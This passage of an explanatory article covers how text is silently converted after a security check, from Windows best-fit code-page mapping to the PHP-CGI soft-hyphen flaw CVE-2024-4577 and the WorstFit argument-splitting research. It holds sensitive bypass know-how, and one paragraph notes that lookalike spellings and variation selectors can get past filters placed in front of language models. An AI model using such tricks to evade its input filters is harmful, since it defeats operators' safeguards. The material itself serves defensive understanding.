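# Silent character conversion after a security check, from Windows best-fit mapping to language models

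## Character encodings, and checks made before the text changes

Silent character conversion occurs when software changes text, unasked and without an error message, after the text has been checked but before a program acts on it. This matters for security because the program acts on a different string from the one that was checked. The best-documented case is the "best-fit" mapping in Microsoft Windows, which replaces a character missing from an older character set with one that Microsoft judged similar.

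*WorstFit* (Tsai and Splitline, 2025) describes a small Python web service that shows the effect. A visitor supplies part of a web address, and the service starts the download program wget with that address as one of its arguments. On Windows, a quotation mark can end one argument and let another begin. Python's standard library follows Microsoft's rules for command lines and puts a backslash before every quotation mark, so that wget treats the mark as ordinary text. The visitor instead sends fullwidth quotation marks, a wide form meant for East Asian text, which Python leaves unchanged because they have no role in a command line. But on a machine set to English, Windows converts them to plain quotation marks when wget retrieves its command line, and these have no backslash before them. The visitor can now add options to wget. Tsai and Splitline used one to start the Windows calculator, the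 customary proof that an attacker can run programs on a machine.

### Code points, encodings and code pages

Unicode, the standard used for nearly all current text, gives each character a number called its code point. A code point is usually written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. A is U+0041, the ordinary quotation mark is U+0022, and the fullwidth quotation mark is U+FF02. Version 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September, has 172,808 characters.

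An encoding turns code points into bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one to four bytes per character. UTF-16, which Windows uses internally, uses two or four. MDN's glossary entry *Code point* gives the example of the Cyrillic letter Ф (U+0424), which is D0 A4 in UTF-8 and 04 24 in UTF-16. Both encodings cover all of Unicode, so a program can convert valid text from one to the other and back without losing anything.

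Windows calls its older character sets code pages. A single-byte code page has room for 256 characters, according to Microsoft, and the pages for Japanese and Chinese fit more by using two bytes for some characters. The first 128 places hold ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The rest vary by language or region. For example, code page 1252 uses them for Western European letters, and code page 932 uses them for Japanese. None of these pages can hold all of Unicode, so converting from Unicode to one of them is lossy. Different inputs can give the same output, and nobody can tell afterwards which input it was.

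Windows still performs such conversions because of a decision from the early 1990s. Windows NT 3.1 of 1993 already used a 16-bit form of Unicode internally, according to *Use UTF-16 Interfaces to Ship Windows Code*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU. But it still had to support 8-bit text, and C does not allow two functions to share a name, so Microsoft provided many functions in two versions with different names. GetCommandLineA, an ANSI function, returns a program's command line in the active code page, while GetCommandLineW, a wide function, returns it in UTF-16. (The A refers to an American National Standards Institute draft that code page 1252 was based on, but Microsoft (2023) calls the label a misnomer.) Since Windows keeps the command line in UTF-16, every call to GetCommandLineA involves a conversion.

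The ANSI functions have outlived their original purpose because old programs still call them. According to Microsoft's documentation, a program has been able to opt into UTF-8 as its own code page since the May 2019 Windows update, and its ANSI functions then typically work in UTF-8. But Microsoft says the default on PCs "will remain legacy" for compatibility.

### Resemblance and grammar

Fullwidth characters exist because East Asian typography sets each character in a square of the same size, and older East Asian character sets had separate codes for narrow and wide Latin letters. Unicode kept the distinction. The fullwidth versions of ASCII characters are in the same order as the originals, so adding hexadecimal FEE0 to an ASCII character's code point gives its fullwidth version. For example, the slash, U+002F, becomes U+FF0F.

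They belong to a larger family of lookalike characters, which resemble other characters but have their own code points. Davis (2004), in the first draft of a Unicode report on security, gave the example of the domain name top.com with a Greek omicron in place of the Latin o. A person cannot see the difference, but a program that compares code points detects it immediately. In the wget case, by contrast, a person might well notice the odd wide quotation marks, but Python treated them as harmless characters, and the damage occurred when a later component converted them into the characters they resemble. Whether a lookalike is converted in this way depends entirely on the later component.

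The change is most harmful when it produces a metacharacter, a character that the receiving program treats as syntax. In a command line, a quotation mark groups words into one argument and a hyphen usually opens an option. In a file path, a slash separates folders. Escaping means marking a metacharacter, often with a backslash, so that the receiving program takes it literally. Escaping serves the same purpose as rejecting or filtering text, so *validator* here means code that does any of the three. The *consumer* is whatever acts on the text afterwards, such as a program, database or file system.

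The consumer can also be a language model, a program that writes one token at a time by computing how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and choosing one. Tokens are the word pieces or short runs of bytes into which software cuts text before the model processes it. Operators often put an input filter in front of a model. The filter may be a word list, a rule or a classifier (a program trained to sort text into allowed and forbidden). Models can often interpret misspelled or lookalike text as the plain text it stands for, so a filter that searches for a word may let through a spelling that the model treats as the same word. Variation selectors are invisible characters that normally pick a variant of the character before them. Research had shown that sequences of them can also be used to attack AI applications, and with version 18.0 the Unicode Consortium recommended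 that software make irregular uses of them visible.

### When a check is sound

Call the validator V, the text x and the conversion T. The validator examines x, but the consumer acts on T(x). The check is sound only if, for every x,

V(x) = accept ⟹ T(x) is safe.

Programmers usually ensure a different condition, that V(x) = accept implies that *x* is safe. The two conditions are equivalent if T changes nothing. Otherwise, the programmer's condition is not enough to determine what the consumer will do.

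Three characters are enough for a counterexample. Suppose that V rejects any text containing an ASCII quotation mark or an ASCII hyphen, and that the consumer calls GetCommandLineA on a machine with code page 1252. Microsoft's *GetCommandLineA function (processenv.h)* documents these conversions:

| Character in x | Code point | Character in T(x) | Byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ＂ (fullwidth quotation mark) | U+FF02 | " | 22 |
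| ‐ (typographic hyphen) | U+2010 | - | 2D |
| Ā (A with macron) | U+0100 | A | 41 |

V checks for U+0022 and U+002D, finds neither and accepts. The consumer then receives `"-A`, which contains both. V is therefore unsound, even though its list of forbidden characters is complete. The third row looks harmless, but Microsoft warns that if x names a file, the program will operate on the wrong one, because it receives an A where the user typed Ā. Being free of metacharacters is therefore not enough to make a string safe.

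The idea is older than the Windows attacks. In 2004, Davis described a "gatekeeper" that lets only safe data into a system, and the problem that arises when a component inside treats two texts as identical but the gatekeeper flagged only one of them as unsafe. A 2014 draft of the same report by the Unicode Consortium gives the example of a gatekeeper that searches for the word "delete". It misses "DELETE", which a later component may convert to lowercase. It also misses the word in circled letters (ⓓⓔⓛⓔⓣⓔ), which become plain letters under normalization, a standard procedure for replacing variant forms of characters with basic ones, and "deXlete", where X stands for a code point that a later process silently drops.

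A table of dangerous substitutions is not enough to cover the "deXlete" case, in which the conversion drops X and leaves "delete". The draft gives as a cardinal rule that a conversion should avoid "creating a character where no valid character previously existed", but dropping X creates no character, since every letter of "delete" was already in the text. T therefore has to stand for everything that happens to the whole string, including deletions. The Unicode Consortium has not maintained its *Unicode Security Considerations* since 2014, and some of the document's recommendations may conflict with newer standards, but the gatekeeper argument does not depend on them.

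### Four repairs

The condition can fail only if T turns an accepted text into an unsafe one, which leaves four ways to restore it:

1. Check T(x) instead of x.
2. Accept only those x that T leaves unchanged.
3. Remove T.
4. Pass the text in such a way that its characters can no longer act as grammar.

To check T(x), the validator must run exactly the conversion that the consumer will run. This can be hard because T can depend on a machine's settings. Tsai and Splitline note that the yen sign (U+00A5) becomes a backslash on code page 932 and a Y on the Central European code page 1250, and stays a yen sign on most others. A validator can therefore check the correct result for its own machine but the wrong one for a consumer on another machine. A further conversion can also make the check unreliable. If the program passes on T(x) and the consumer converts it again, the consumer acts on T(T(x)).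 This is harmless when the second conversion changes nothing, but decoding a web address a second time can change it. Web addresses can write a character as a percent sign and a number, so %253C decodes to %3C, which decodes to the metacharacter <.

A program can accept only unchanged text by using a round-trip test, which converts the text to the code page and back, then rejects it if the result differs from the original. If the validator found the original text safe and conversion leaves it unchanged, the converted text is safe too. The Unicode Consortium's draft recommends this kind of test for one case, text containing placeholders for bytes that a converter could not interpret. The test also prevents honest users from using some characters. On a machine with code page 1252, for example, it would reject any name containing Ā.

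Removing T is the cleanest of the four. For command lines, Microsoft says a program can do this by calling GetCommandLineW or by setting UTF-8 as its code page. Both methods change the consumer. Calling GetCommandLineW requires changing wget's source code and rebuilding it. Setting the code page doesn't, because Microsoft documents how to add the setting to an existing executable with a command-line tool, but the author of the Python service would first have to know that wget needed it.

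If text is passed so that it cannot act as grammar, the boundaries between pieces of text no longer depend on the characters inside them. UNIX-like systems pass arguments to a new program as an array of separate strings, so a stray quotation mark cannot split one. Windows passes a single string, which each program must split itself. The Python service in the opening case supplied its arguments as a list, but on Windows, Python has to join the list into one string before wget can start. Even an array protects only the boundaries between arguments. A hyphen at the start of an argument may still open an option, and a slash in a file name still separates folders.

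### Convert first, then validate

Security guides usually summarize this as a rule to convert input before validating it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed the opposite order as an error since 2006. Its example is a Java program that accepts a file path if it begins with `/safe_dir/`. An attacker can supply `/safe_dir/../`, where the two dots mean "the folder above". This path passes the test but then resolves to `/`, the top of the file system. The corrected program resolves the path before testing it. MITRE adds that a program should not decode the same input twice.

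Microsoft's *Code pages and security issues* extends the rule to character sets. It advises running security tests after any conversions, and repeating them if the data needs decoding again after transmission. Microsoft's *Security Considerations* gives the example of a web form that accepts a file name but no path. If somebody types `c:\windows` in fullwidth characters and the form looks for a colon and a backslash before normalization, the check finds neither, and normalization then produces both.

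This is good advice where one programmer controls both steps. In the Java example, the check and the conversion are a line or two apart, and the fix is to swap them. The rule is little help to a programmer who does not know that T exists, and in the wget case it is hard to say who would have known. The conversion happens inside wget, after Python has finished its work, so Python cannot delay its check until after the conversion. Wget's own code does not need to call an ANSI function either. A C program conventionally begins with a function called main, and the compiler adds startup code that fetches the command line through an ANSI function before main runs. Programmers who call Windows directly may still not see which version they get, because they can write a generic name such as GetCommandLine and a compile-time setting adds the A or the W, as Microsoft's *Conventions for Function Prototypes*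 describes.

Knowing that a conversion happens is not enough to predict its result. Microsoft's reasons for caution include mislabelled code pages, two Windows components that convert slightly differently, and systems that replace an unknown character with a question mark where others drop it.

In January 2025, just after Tsai and Splitline published their work, Kaz Kylheku asked on the mailing list of Cygwin, which lets UNIX software run on Windows, whether Cygwin programs were exposed. Another participant replied that the source code was open and anyone could look. A search found Cygwin's own replacement for GetCommandLineA, and Kylheku saw that it called the Windows routine that performs best-fit mapping. If Cygwin relied on this function for command lines, Kylheku wrote, it was probably vulnerable. Vinschen (2025), in *Cygwin main function*, answered that it did not, because the function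 was a wrapper for external applications and Cygwin's real handling of command lines was in another file. A web developer who runs a copy of wget compiled by a volunteer has much less to go on when judging whether it is exposed than these participants, who had the complete source code and a developer to correct them.

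## How Windows best-fit mapping chooses a replacement character

Windows programs convert Unicode text to a code page with a function called WideCharToMultiByte. A program gives it a string in UTF-16, the number of a code page and some optional settings, and gets back a string of bytes. There are three possible outcomes for each character:

1. If the code page contains the character, the function writes that character's byte or bytes.
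2. If the code page lacks it but Microsoft has assigned a best-fit replacement, the function writes the replacement.
3. If there is no replacement either, the function writes a default character, usually a question mark.

The function can treat the first two outcomes the same way. Microsoft's *Pseudocode for Mapping a UTF-16 String to a Codepage String* first determines which code page to use, since a program can ask for the machine's own instead of giving a number. If the code page is UTF-8, the procedure uses a separate algorithm without best-fit mapping. Otherwise, it opens a data file for the code page, such as bestfit1252.txt for page 1252, and looks up each character in a table named WCTABLE. If it finds a row, it writes the value in that row, using one byte if the value is below 256 and two bytes if not. If it finds no row, it writes the default character.

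Exact matches and best-fit replacements are rows in the same table. In the example that Microsoft's *WCTABLE* gives for a single-byte code page, one row maps the letter a (U+0061) to byte 0x61, and another maps the fullwidth a (U+FF41) to the same byte. Only a comment at the end of the second row marks it as a best-fit mapping, and the lookup does not use the comment. A fullwidth quotation mark therefore converts without an error, just as an ordinary letter does.

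The lookup also ignores the characters on either side. Kaplan (2005), in *A few of the gotchas of WideCharToMultiByte*, gives the example of å, which Unicode can write as one code point or as a plain a followed by a combining ring (U+030A). Code page 1252 includes å, so the single code point converts correctly. The two-part version becomes a° because the best-fit table maps the ring on its own to the degree sign. A program can avoid this with the WC_COMPOSITECHECK flag, which makes WideCharToMultiByte try to join such pairs before looking them up.

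### The flag and its round-trip test

The flag WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS turns best-fit mapping off. To apply it, the function must distinguish best-fit rows from exact ones, and the data files make this possible. Ewell (2012) explained on the Unicode mailing list, in *Re: cp1252 decoder implementation*, that each file has a second table, MBTABLE, which converts from the code page back to Unicode.

Microsoft's *WideCharToMultiByte function (stringapiset.h)* defines the flag by the round-trip test, applied to one character at a time. If a character fails, the function writes the default character instead. Call the character c, the default character d, the first table W and the second table M. Without the flag, the result is

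W(c) if W has a row for c, and d otherwise.

With the flag, it is

W(c) if W has a row for c and M(W(c)) = c, and d otherwise.

The fullwidth a (U+FF41) fails the round-trip test because Windows converts it to byte 0x61, then converts that byte back to the ordinary a (U+0061). The ordinary a passes because it converts to the same byte and back to itself.

Wine, which runs Windows programs on other operating systems, has its own version of the function. In *WideCharToMultiByte implementation* (Julliard, 2000), the test for single-byte pages is one comparison, `cp2uni[ch] == wch`, which checks whether the byte maps back to the original character. Wine runs the test only when the caller has set the flag or the lookup has produced the default character. The second case needs the test because a question mark in the output may be a real question mark from the input or a sign that the lookup failed.

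*10. Operating systems*, a chapter of an online guide to Unicode for programmers, compares results with and without the flag. *10. Operating systems* gives these examples:

| Character | Code page | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ÿ (U+00FF) | 932 | y | ? |
| Ł (U+0141) | 1252 | L | ? |
| € (U+20AC) | 1252 | € (byte 80) | € (byte 80) |

The flag replaces characters that fail the test instead of rejecting the text, so the conversion is still lossy. As Kaplan (2005), in *If the shoe [best-]fits*, pointed out, a question mark loses information just as a wrong letter does. It can also have a special meaning, such as a wildcard in a Windows file search. To reject the text, a program also has to pass a pointer through which the function reports whether it needed the default character. If the program sets the flag and refuses any text that needed the default character, the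 conversion is strict.

Without the flag, the pointer can miss best-fit replacements, even though Microsoft's description of it as showing whether some character "cannot be represented in the specified code page" seems to cover them all. Julliard's code counts a best-fit result as valid unless the caller has set the flag, so the pointer does not report the replacement. If Windows does the same, a programmer who checks the pointer for lost characters but forgets the flag will wrongly conclude that none were lost.

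Microsoft notes that the function runs faster with no flags, and Wine's code suggests a reason. When the caller sets no flags, Wine uses a loop that converts sixteen characters at a time by lookup, without any tests. Some code pages don't support the flag. With UTF-8, for example, the function fails if a program passes it, although UTF-8 conversion doesn't need it.

### √π⁷≤∞ on code page 1252

Tsai and Splitline show the default behaviour with an environment variable, a named setting that one program can pass to another. In their example, the value is √π⁷≤∞. A program that reads it with the wide function GetEnvironmentVariableW gets the same five characters, but one that uses GetEnvironmentVariableA on a machine with code page 1252 gets vp7=8.

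| Character | Code point | Byte | Result | Code point on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √ | U+221A | 76 | v | U+0076 |
| π | U+03C0 | 70 | p | U+0070 |
| ⁷ | U+2077 | 37 | 7 | U+0037 |
| ≤ | U+2264 | 3D | = | U+003D |
| ∞ | U+221E | 38 | 8 | U+0038 |

None of the code points in the last column matches the original, so the same text would become five question marks if the flag were set.

The five replacements rely on different kinds of similarity. The root sign looks roughly like a v, and the infinity sign looks like an 8 on its side. Tsai and Splitline opened their conference talk with a made-up bank robbery in which the hacker sets an account balance to ∞ and finds $8 in it. Pi shares the sound of p but not its shape. The raised 7 becomes an ordinary 7, so it is no longer an exponent. The replacement for ≤ keeps "equal to" but drops "less than", which changes the meaning of the expression.

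The same character may survive on another code page. Microsoft's example for a double-byte page contains an infinity sign, so ∞ needs no replacement. A row in the example maps ∞ to the value 8187, which the function writes as the bytes 81 and 87.

### Risky characters by code page

The rows that end in a metacharacter are the ones useful to an attacker. The table adds the typographic hyphen from Microsoft's GetCommandLineA documentation to the mappings that Tsai and Splitline list.

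| Character | Code point | Becomes | Code pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullwidth quotation mark | U+FF02 | " | 874, 1250 to 1258 |
| Fullwidth slash | U+FF0F | / | 874, 1250 to 1258 |
| Fullwidth backslash | U+FF3C | \ | 874, 1250 to 1258 |
| Yen sign | U+00A5 | \ | 932 |
| Won sign | U+20A9 | \ | 949 |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | - | 932, 936, 950 |
| Typographic hyphen | U+2010 | - | 1252 |

Code page 874 is for Thai, 936 for Simplified Chinese, 949 for Korean and 950 for Traditional Chinese. Pages 1250 to 1258 cover Central European languages, Cyrillic, Western European languages, Greek, Turkish, Hebrew, Arabic, the Baltic languages and Vietnamese.

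Fullwidth characters, which belong to East Asian typography, cause no trouble on the East Asian code pages because those pages contain them. In Microsoft's double-byte example, the fullwidth a has its own value, 8281, and comes through unchanged. On an English or Arabic machine, the code page has no fullwidth letters, so Windows uses a best-fit row to replace them. A developer who tests only with the characters of the local language is unlikely to notice this replacement.

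Tsai and Splitline trace the yen sign's link with the backslash to ISO 646, a seven-bit standard that let countries assign some codes to characters of their own. Japan's version put the yen sign at 5C, where ASCII has the backslash. A later eight-bit standard put the yen sign at A5, and Unicode now has separate code points for the two characters. According to Microsoft, conversion to a Japanese code page sends both to the same character, and programs should usually refuse U+00A5 in text that may become a file name on the older FAT file system. The mapping preserves a convention in which the yen sign separated folders in a path, and is not based on resemblance. The won sign has the same role on Korean systems.

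The soft hyphen is normally invisible and marks where a word may break at the end of a line. On the Japanese and Chinese code pages it becomes a real hyphen, which can start a command-line option. Changing the machine's language is therefore not a general defence, because moving from code page 1252 to a Chinese code page protects programs against fullwidth quotation marks but exposes them to soft hyphens.

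### Data without a rule

The mappings in a best-fit table cannot be worked out from a general rule. Steele, who worked on international support at Microsoft, wrote in *Windows-1252 Best Fit tables* that the files on Unicode.org are more or less raw copies from the Windows Vista source code. He called the best-fit behaviour "pretty inconsistent, random, and sometimes funny", and wrote that the tables may miss obvious lookalikes and include unexpected mappings "based on an individual whim". Microsoft had not updated the tables for newer characters and did not intend to.

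In *Best fit*, a mailing-list message about the file for code page 1252, Frank asked where its 698 rows had come from. Each of the page's 256 bytes can convert back to only one character, so at least 442 of the 698 characters cannot be recovered after conversion. Some of the rows quoted in the message are sensible, such as the one that turns a subscript 9 into 9. The lira sign becomes the pound sign, which looks similar but changes the amount of money, and the peseta sign becomes the letter P.

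The number of such rows varies widely between code pages. Kaplan called the mappings "pretty uneven" and suggested that "better than nothing" would be a more accurate name than best fit. He also gave the best argument for having them, which is that code page 1256, for Arabic, has no Arabic digits, so best-fit mapping turns them into the ASCII digits 0 to 9. A price or date in the wrong style of digit is much more useful to a reader than a row of question marks. On page 1250, both Å and Æ become A, which misspells a name but may still let someone recognize it. These replacements help a person reading the text, but not a program that uses it as a command or a file name.

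The rows follow no rule, so a validator cannot rely on a standard procedure to predict them. Unicode compatibility normalization converts fullwidth characters and the superscript 7 to their plain equivalents, as Windows does on code page 1252. But it leaves √, π, ≤, ∞, the yen sign, the soft hyphen and the typographic hyphen unchanged. A filter that normalizes text and then looks for a backslash would stop the fullwidth backslash but let the yen sign through.

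The exact tables are public and do not change, so a validator could in principle use them. Microsoft's *Supported Codepage Data Files* identifies the published files as the data for the conversion. In *RE: data for cp1252*, Steele (2012) told a programmer that the behaviour he had observed on page 1252 matched the file. Unicode.org also has an older set of Windows tables, but Steele explained that somebody had put those into a normal form that lacked the best-fit rows. A validator built on the older table would treat a fullwidth quotation mark as a character that page 1252 cannot express, although Windows will convert it to an ordinary quotation mark. Other software can also differ from Microsoft's file. Frank noticed that the file gives the question mark as the default character, while ICU, a widely used Unicode library, proposed byte 1A, a control character.

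### Conversions that start without a request

A programmer who calls WideCharToMultiByte is asking for a conversion and can set the flag, but many conversions happen inside calls made for another purpose. The main examples are calls to the ANSI functions, such as GetCurrentDirectoryA, which returns the folder a program is working in, and FindFirstFileA, which returns the names of files. According to Tsai and Splitline, Windows usually converts the text for these functions with an internal routine called RtlUnicodeStringToAnsiString and sometimes with WideCharToMultiByte. Tsai and Splitline also saw best-fit behaviour in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of the users and computers on a network.

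A program written in standard C can be affected even if it contains no Windows function names. The C runtime, the library that supplies the language's standard functions, implements some of them on Windows by calling ANSI functions. For example, getenv, which reads an environment variable, and getcwd, which returns the current folder, both work this way. Microsoft's runtime has wide versions, \_wgetenv and \_wgetcwd, but a program written for UNIX has no reason to use them.

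The most common trigger is probably the compiler's start-up code, as in the wget case. It prepares argv, the list of arguments that a C program receives in the line `int main(int argc, char* argv[])`. Tsai and Splitline identify the functions involved, and the work they do comes in four stages:

1. The program starts at mainCRTStartup, a function that the compiler has added, and not at main.
2. The runtime obtains the command line by calling GetCommandLineA. Windows converts the text from UTF-16 to the code page at this point.
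3. A runtime function named parse_command_line splits the converted text into arguments, using spaces, quotation marks and backslashes as its guide.
4. The start-up code calls main and passes it the finished list as argv.

The order of the second and third stages makes this dangerous. The runtime looks for quotation marks after Windows has converted the text, and the conversion can create new ones, so a fullwidth quotation mark can split an argument. The list that main receives doesn't show that the text was changed. The original is still available from GetCommandLineW, but a programmer would need a reason to compare the two.

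The clipboard also converts text. It can hold the same text in several formats, and if a program requests a missing one, Windows makes it from another. Microsoft's *Resolving an ambiguity in the Windows clipboard automated text conversion table* (2025) gives the order of preference. If somebody copies text from a program that supplies only Unicode and pastes it into one that requests code-page text, Windows calls WideCharToMultiByte. It takes the code page from the language setting stored with the clipboard's contents, which may not be the machine's own code page. The post does not mention flags, but with the function's defaults, a fullwidth quotation mark could become a plain one between copying and pasting.

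Best-fit mapping was also the default in .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#. Microsoft's *Understanding Encodings* explains that older programs rely on it and advises most new ones to avoid it for security reasons. It says, for example, that a program should never apply best-fit mapping to a domain name. Microsoft separately advises against the setting Encoding.Default, noting that it uses best-fit behaviour, "which is bad".

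### Warnings from 2005 to 2009

Microsoft had warned programmers about the mappings by February 2005, when Kaplan quoted a passage from its documentation on a Microsoft developer blog. The passage is still in the documentation in nearly the same words. In it, Microsoft tells programmers to always use WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS for strings that need validation, such as file names and user names, because a replacement may look similar but mean something very different. The example is ∞ becoming 8. Kaplan explained the two paths through the function clearly, but he focused on lost information and the odd choices in the tables. He did not discuss what would happen if somebody deliberately chose characters for their replacements. A reader made that connection in a comment four years later, linking to a paper on attacking databases in this way.

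Kaplan returned to the function twice that April. His post of 18 April explains how the flags interact and recommends the one that joins å back together, to get the most accurate text. *Encoding APIs and Security Concerns, APIs and Security Decisions* (Kaplan, 2005), posted two days later, is specifically about security. The main danger it describes is the buffer overrun, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. This can easily happen because the function measures its input in characters and its output in bytes. The post also covers strings that lack an end marker. It does not mention best-fit mapping, even though Kaplan had quoted the advice on validation only two months earlier.

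Microsoft's general page on the security of its international functions comes closer to describing the later attacks. Microsoft says that best-fit mapping is the default, that it can map several strings to the same one, and that a character from an Asian language might become a slash. This nearly describes how to get a path past a filter. Microsoft again recommends the flag, but callers of GetCommandLineA can't set it because the function takes no parameters. In a separate section on ANSI functions, Microsoft tells programmers to make sure that the data they *pass* to such functions is valid in the code page, but doesn't warn them about the data they get back. Microsoft added a warning to the page for GetCommandLineA only after Tsai and Splitline had reported their attacks.

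Yosuke Hasegawa had already discussed the behaviour publicly at Black Hat Japan in 2008, as had Chris Weber at Black Hat USA in 2009, in a talk called "Unicode Security". According to Tsai and Splitline, Hasegawa covered part of their later work on file names under the Japanese code page, and Weber briefly discussed getting past a simple list of forbidden characters. Tsai and Splitline say their own contribution was to show that the conversion affects the whole system, through command lines and environment variables as well as file names.

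These talks do not seem to have become widely known, even among specialists. Tsai and Splitline first encountered the term "best-fit" while testing a 2012 PHP fix with unusual input, when they found that a soft hyphen got past the fix. They found Weber's talk during the research that followed, and learned of Hasegawa's only after publishing.

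## How one command-line argument becomes several

The 2012 fix that led Tsai and Splitline to best-fit mapping was for PHP, a programming language used on a large share of websites. PHP can be connected to a web server through CGI, an old arrangement in which the server starts a separate program for each request. The server describes the request to this program, php-cgi, in environment variables. One of them, QUERY_STRING, holds the text after the question mark in the web address. If that text contains no equals sign, the Apache web server also passes it to php-cgi on the command line.

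A visitor could therefore write an option for php-cgi into a web address. The group De Eindbazen reported the flaw in 2012, and it became CVE-2012-1823 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Orlando (2012) explained in *PHP-CGI query string parameter vulnerability* that one option displays a page's source code and that a visitor could also use options to run code on the server.

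### The leading-hyphen check

PHP's developers made php-cgi ignore its arguments if the query string looked like an option. In the public bug report, PHP's *VU#520827* (2012), one contributor suggested searching for a hyphen anywhere in the query string. Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's creator, replied that this would break safe addresses such as one ending in `?top-40`. The final check skips any spaces at the start and checks only whether the next character is a hyphen.

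PHP released the first version of its check on 3 May 2012, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2012-1823 php* (2012). GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2012-2311* (2012) describes how this version mishandled query strings in which the equals sign was percent-encoded as %3D. Apache looked for a literal equals sign, found none and passed the text on as arguments. PHP's check apparently decoded the text first, found an equals sign and therefore did not treat the text as arguments. Versions 5.3.13 and 5.4.3 corrected this less than a week after the first release.

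The corrected check then held for twelve years, although attackers still targeted servers without it. In March 2022, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the 2012 flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2012-1823 (GCVE-0-2012-1823)* (2012).

The check had a weakness on Windows because it examined one copy of the text while php-cgi took its options from another. A soft hyphen passes it in five steps:

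1. A visitor requests a page with a query string that begins with a percent-encoded soft hyphen and continues with the letter of an option.
2. Apache finds no equals sign, decodes the text and puts it on php-cgi's command line. The soft hyphen is now the code point U+00AD.
3. The start-up code in php-cgi retrieves the command line through an ANSI function. On code pages 932, 936 and 950, Windows converts U+00AD to an ordinary hyphen.
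4. PHP's check reads QUERY_STRING and decodes it. The first byte is AD, but a hyphen is 2D, so the check finds nothing wrong.
5. PHP reads its arguments, finds a hyphen followed by a letter, and treats them as an option.

Best-fit mapping does not alter the copy in QUERY_STRING because that copy is still percent-encoded when PHP retrieves it and so contains only ASCII characters. Code page 1252 includes the soft hyphen, so an English-language machine does not change the character in either copy.

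### CVE-2024-4577 and its two fixes

This second flaw, CVE-2024-4577, scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2024). DEVCORE, where Tsai and Splitline work, confirmed in its *Security Alert* (2024) that a stranger could run code on servers set to Japanese, Simplified Chinese or Traditional Chinese. It could not rule out attacks on machines set to other languages, because people use PHP in too many ways to test them all.

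A server was at risk if the PHP program was in a folder from which Apache would start it at a visitor's request, even if the server did not run its pages through CGI. XAMPP, a popular package that installs Apache and PHP together, was set up this way by default on Windows.

DEVCORE reported the flaw on 7 May 2024, and PHP fixed it on 6 June in versions 8.1.29, 8.2.20 and 8.3.8. PHP no longer maintained the 8.0, 7 and 5 branches, so they got no official fix. DEVCORE supplied an Apache rule for people who could not upgrade, which blocks query strings beginning with an encoded soft hyphen. It fairly called the rule a temporary measure for the three languages, since the rule only adds one more character to the list of forbidden ones.

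PHP's fix used the first of the four repairs described earlier, checking the text after conversion. *Fix GHSA-3qgc-jrrr-25jv* (Ehrhardt, 2024) adapted it for an older version. PHP takes the first character of the decoded query string and, if it is outside ASCII, passes it to WideCharToMultiByte with the machine's code page and no flags. If the function returns a hyphen, php-cgi ignores its arguments.

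That fix also had a gap, CVE-2024-8926. According to GCVE (2024), the fix could fail on machines with a non-standard code page configuration, and the new flaw scored 8.1. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-8926* explains that someone would have to edit the Windows registry so that the ANSI functions used an OEM code page, a type meant mainly for the console, and calls this unlikely on a real server.

Niels Dossche, a PHP developer, stopped trying to imitate the conversion. In versions 8.1.30, 8.2.24 and 8.3.12, php-cgi on Windows skips its arguments whenever it is running for a web server and the query string has no equals sign, so it no longer matters what the first character is or what Windows turns it into. Dossche wrote of the earlier approach, in a note included in Ehrhardt's patch file, that "we'll be fighting that until eternity". PHP's developers had previously considered ignoring the arguments,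 but on Linux this would break scripts whose first line gives options to php-cgi. Dossche accepted that the change would break some existing uses on Windows.

### Attacks on PHP servers

The security company watchTowr published an analysis with working attack code on 7 June, the day after the fix, and ransomware attacks began on 8 June, according to Help Net Security's *PHP command injection flaw exploited to deliver ransomware (CVE-2024-4577)*. Imperva's *CVE-2024-4577 quickly weaponized to distribute “TellYouThePass” Ransomware* identified the malware as a family in use since 2019. CISA put the flaw on its list on 12 June. SC Media's *PHP bug executes RCEs, cryptominers and DDoS attacks* reported that researchers at the network company Akamai saw attackers use the flaw to install remote-control software, cryptocurrency miners and tools for flooding other sites with traffic.

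Starting in January 2025 or earlier, an unknown attacker used the flaw to break into organizations, mostly in Japan. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found targets in technology, telecommunications, entertainment, education and online retail. The attacker tried to steal passwords and set up continued access to the machines. The soft hyphen works on only three code pages, and one of them is the Japanese code page, 932. This may explain the focus on Japan, but Cisco Talos did not give it as the attacker's reason.

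GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers that record attacks, saw a much wider spread. In the same month it counted 1,089 internet addresses trying to use the flaw, with surges in the United States, Singapore, Britain, Spain and India as well as Japan. Many of these attempts would probably have failed against real servers in the first five countries, where code page 1252 is common. GCVE includes figures from a separate set of decoys, run by the Shadowserver Foundation, which still recorded about one attempt a day in the autumn of 2026.

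### WorstFit

In PHP-CGI, the conversion changed what one argument meant, but the visitor had to control the beginning of that argument because a hyphen in the middle would have had no effect. Tsai and Splitline then looked for ways around this limit and for other programs with the same weakness. They presented the results as WorstFit at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2024 and published an article about them in January 2025.

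Tsai and Splitline's main technique for command lines is argument splitting, which makes a program read one argument as several. An attacker who controls only a small part of an argument can use it, because the text after the split becomes a new argument, and the program can read it as an option if it starts with a hyphen. They found the weakness in many command-line programs, including wget, Java, Perl, OpenSSL, Subversion, the PostgreSQL client and the version of curl that its own developers distribute for Windows. Most of these programs came from UNIX-like systems, where this splitting cannot happen.

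### How a Windows program splits its command line

According to Wellons in *The wild west of Windows command line parsing*, Windows passes arguments as a single string because MS-DOS did, and MS-DOS copied the practice from the older CP/M. This made sense when a person typed the string. Today other programs start nearly all processes, and each of these programs has to turn its list of arguments into a string as if somebody had typed it.

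Windows has a function for splitting the string, CommandLineToArgvW, but none for building it, and many programs do not use the splitting function. Wellons compared several language runtimes and found no real standard, so programs may split the same string into different lists. The differences mostly concern unusual cases, and a caller can avoid many of them by building its string in a straightforward way.

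Microsoft's *Parsing C command-line arguments* gives the rules that its C start-up code applies after the program's name:

- A space or tab ends an argument, unless it is inside quotation marks.
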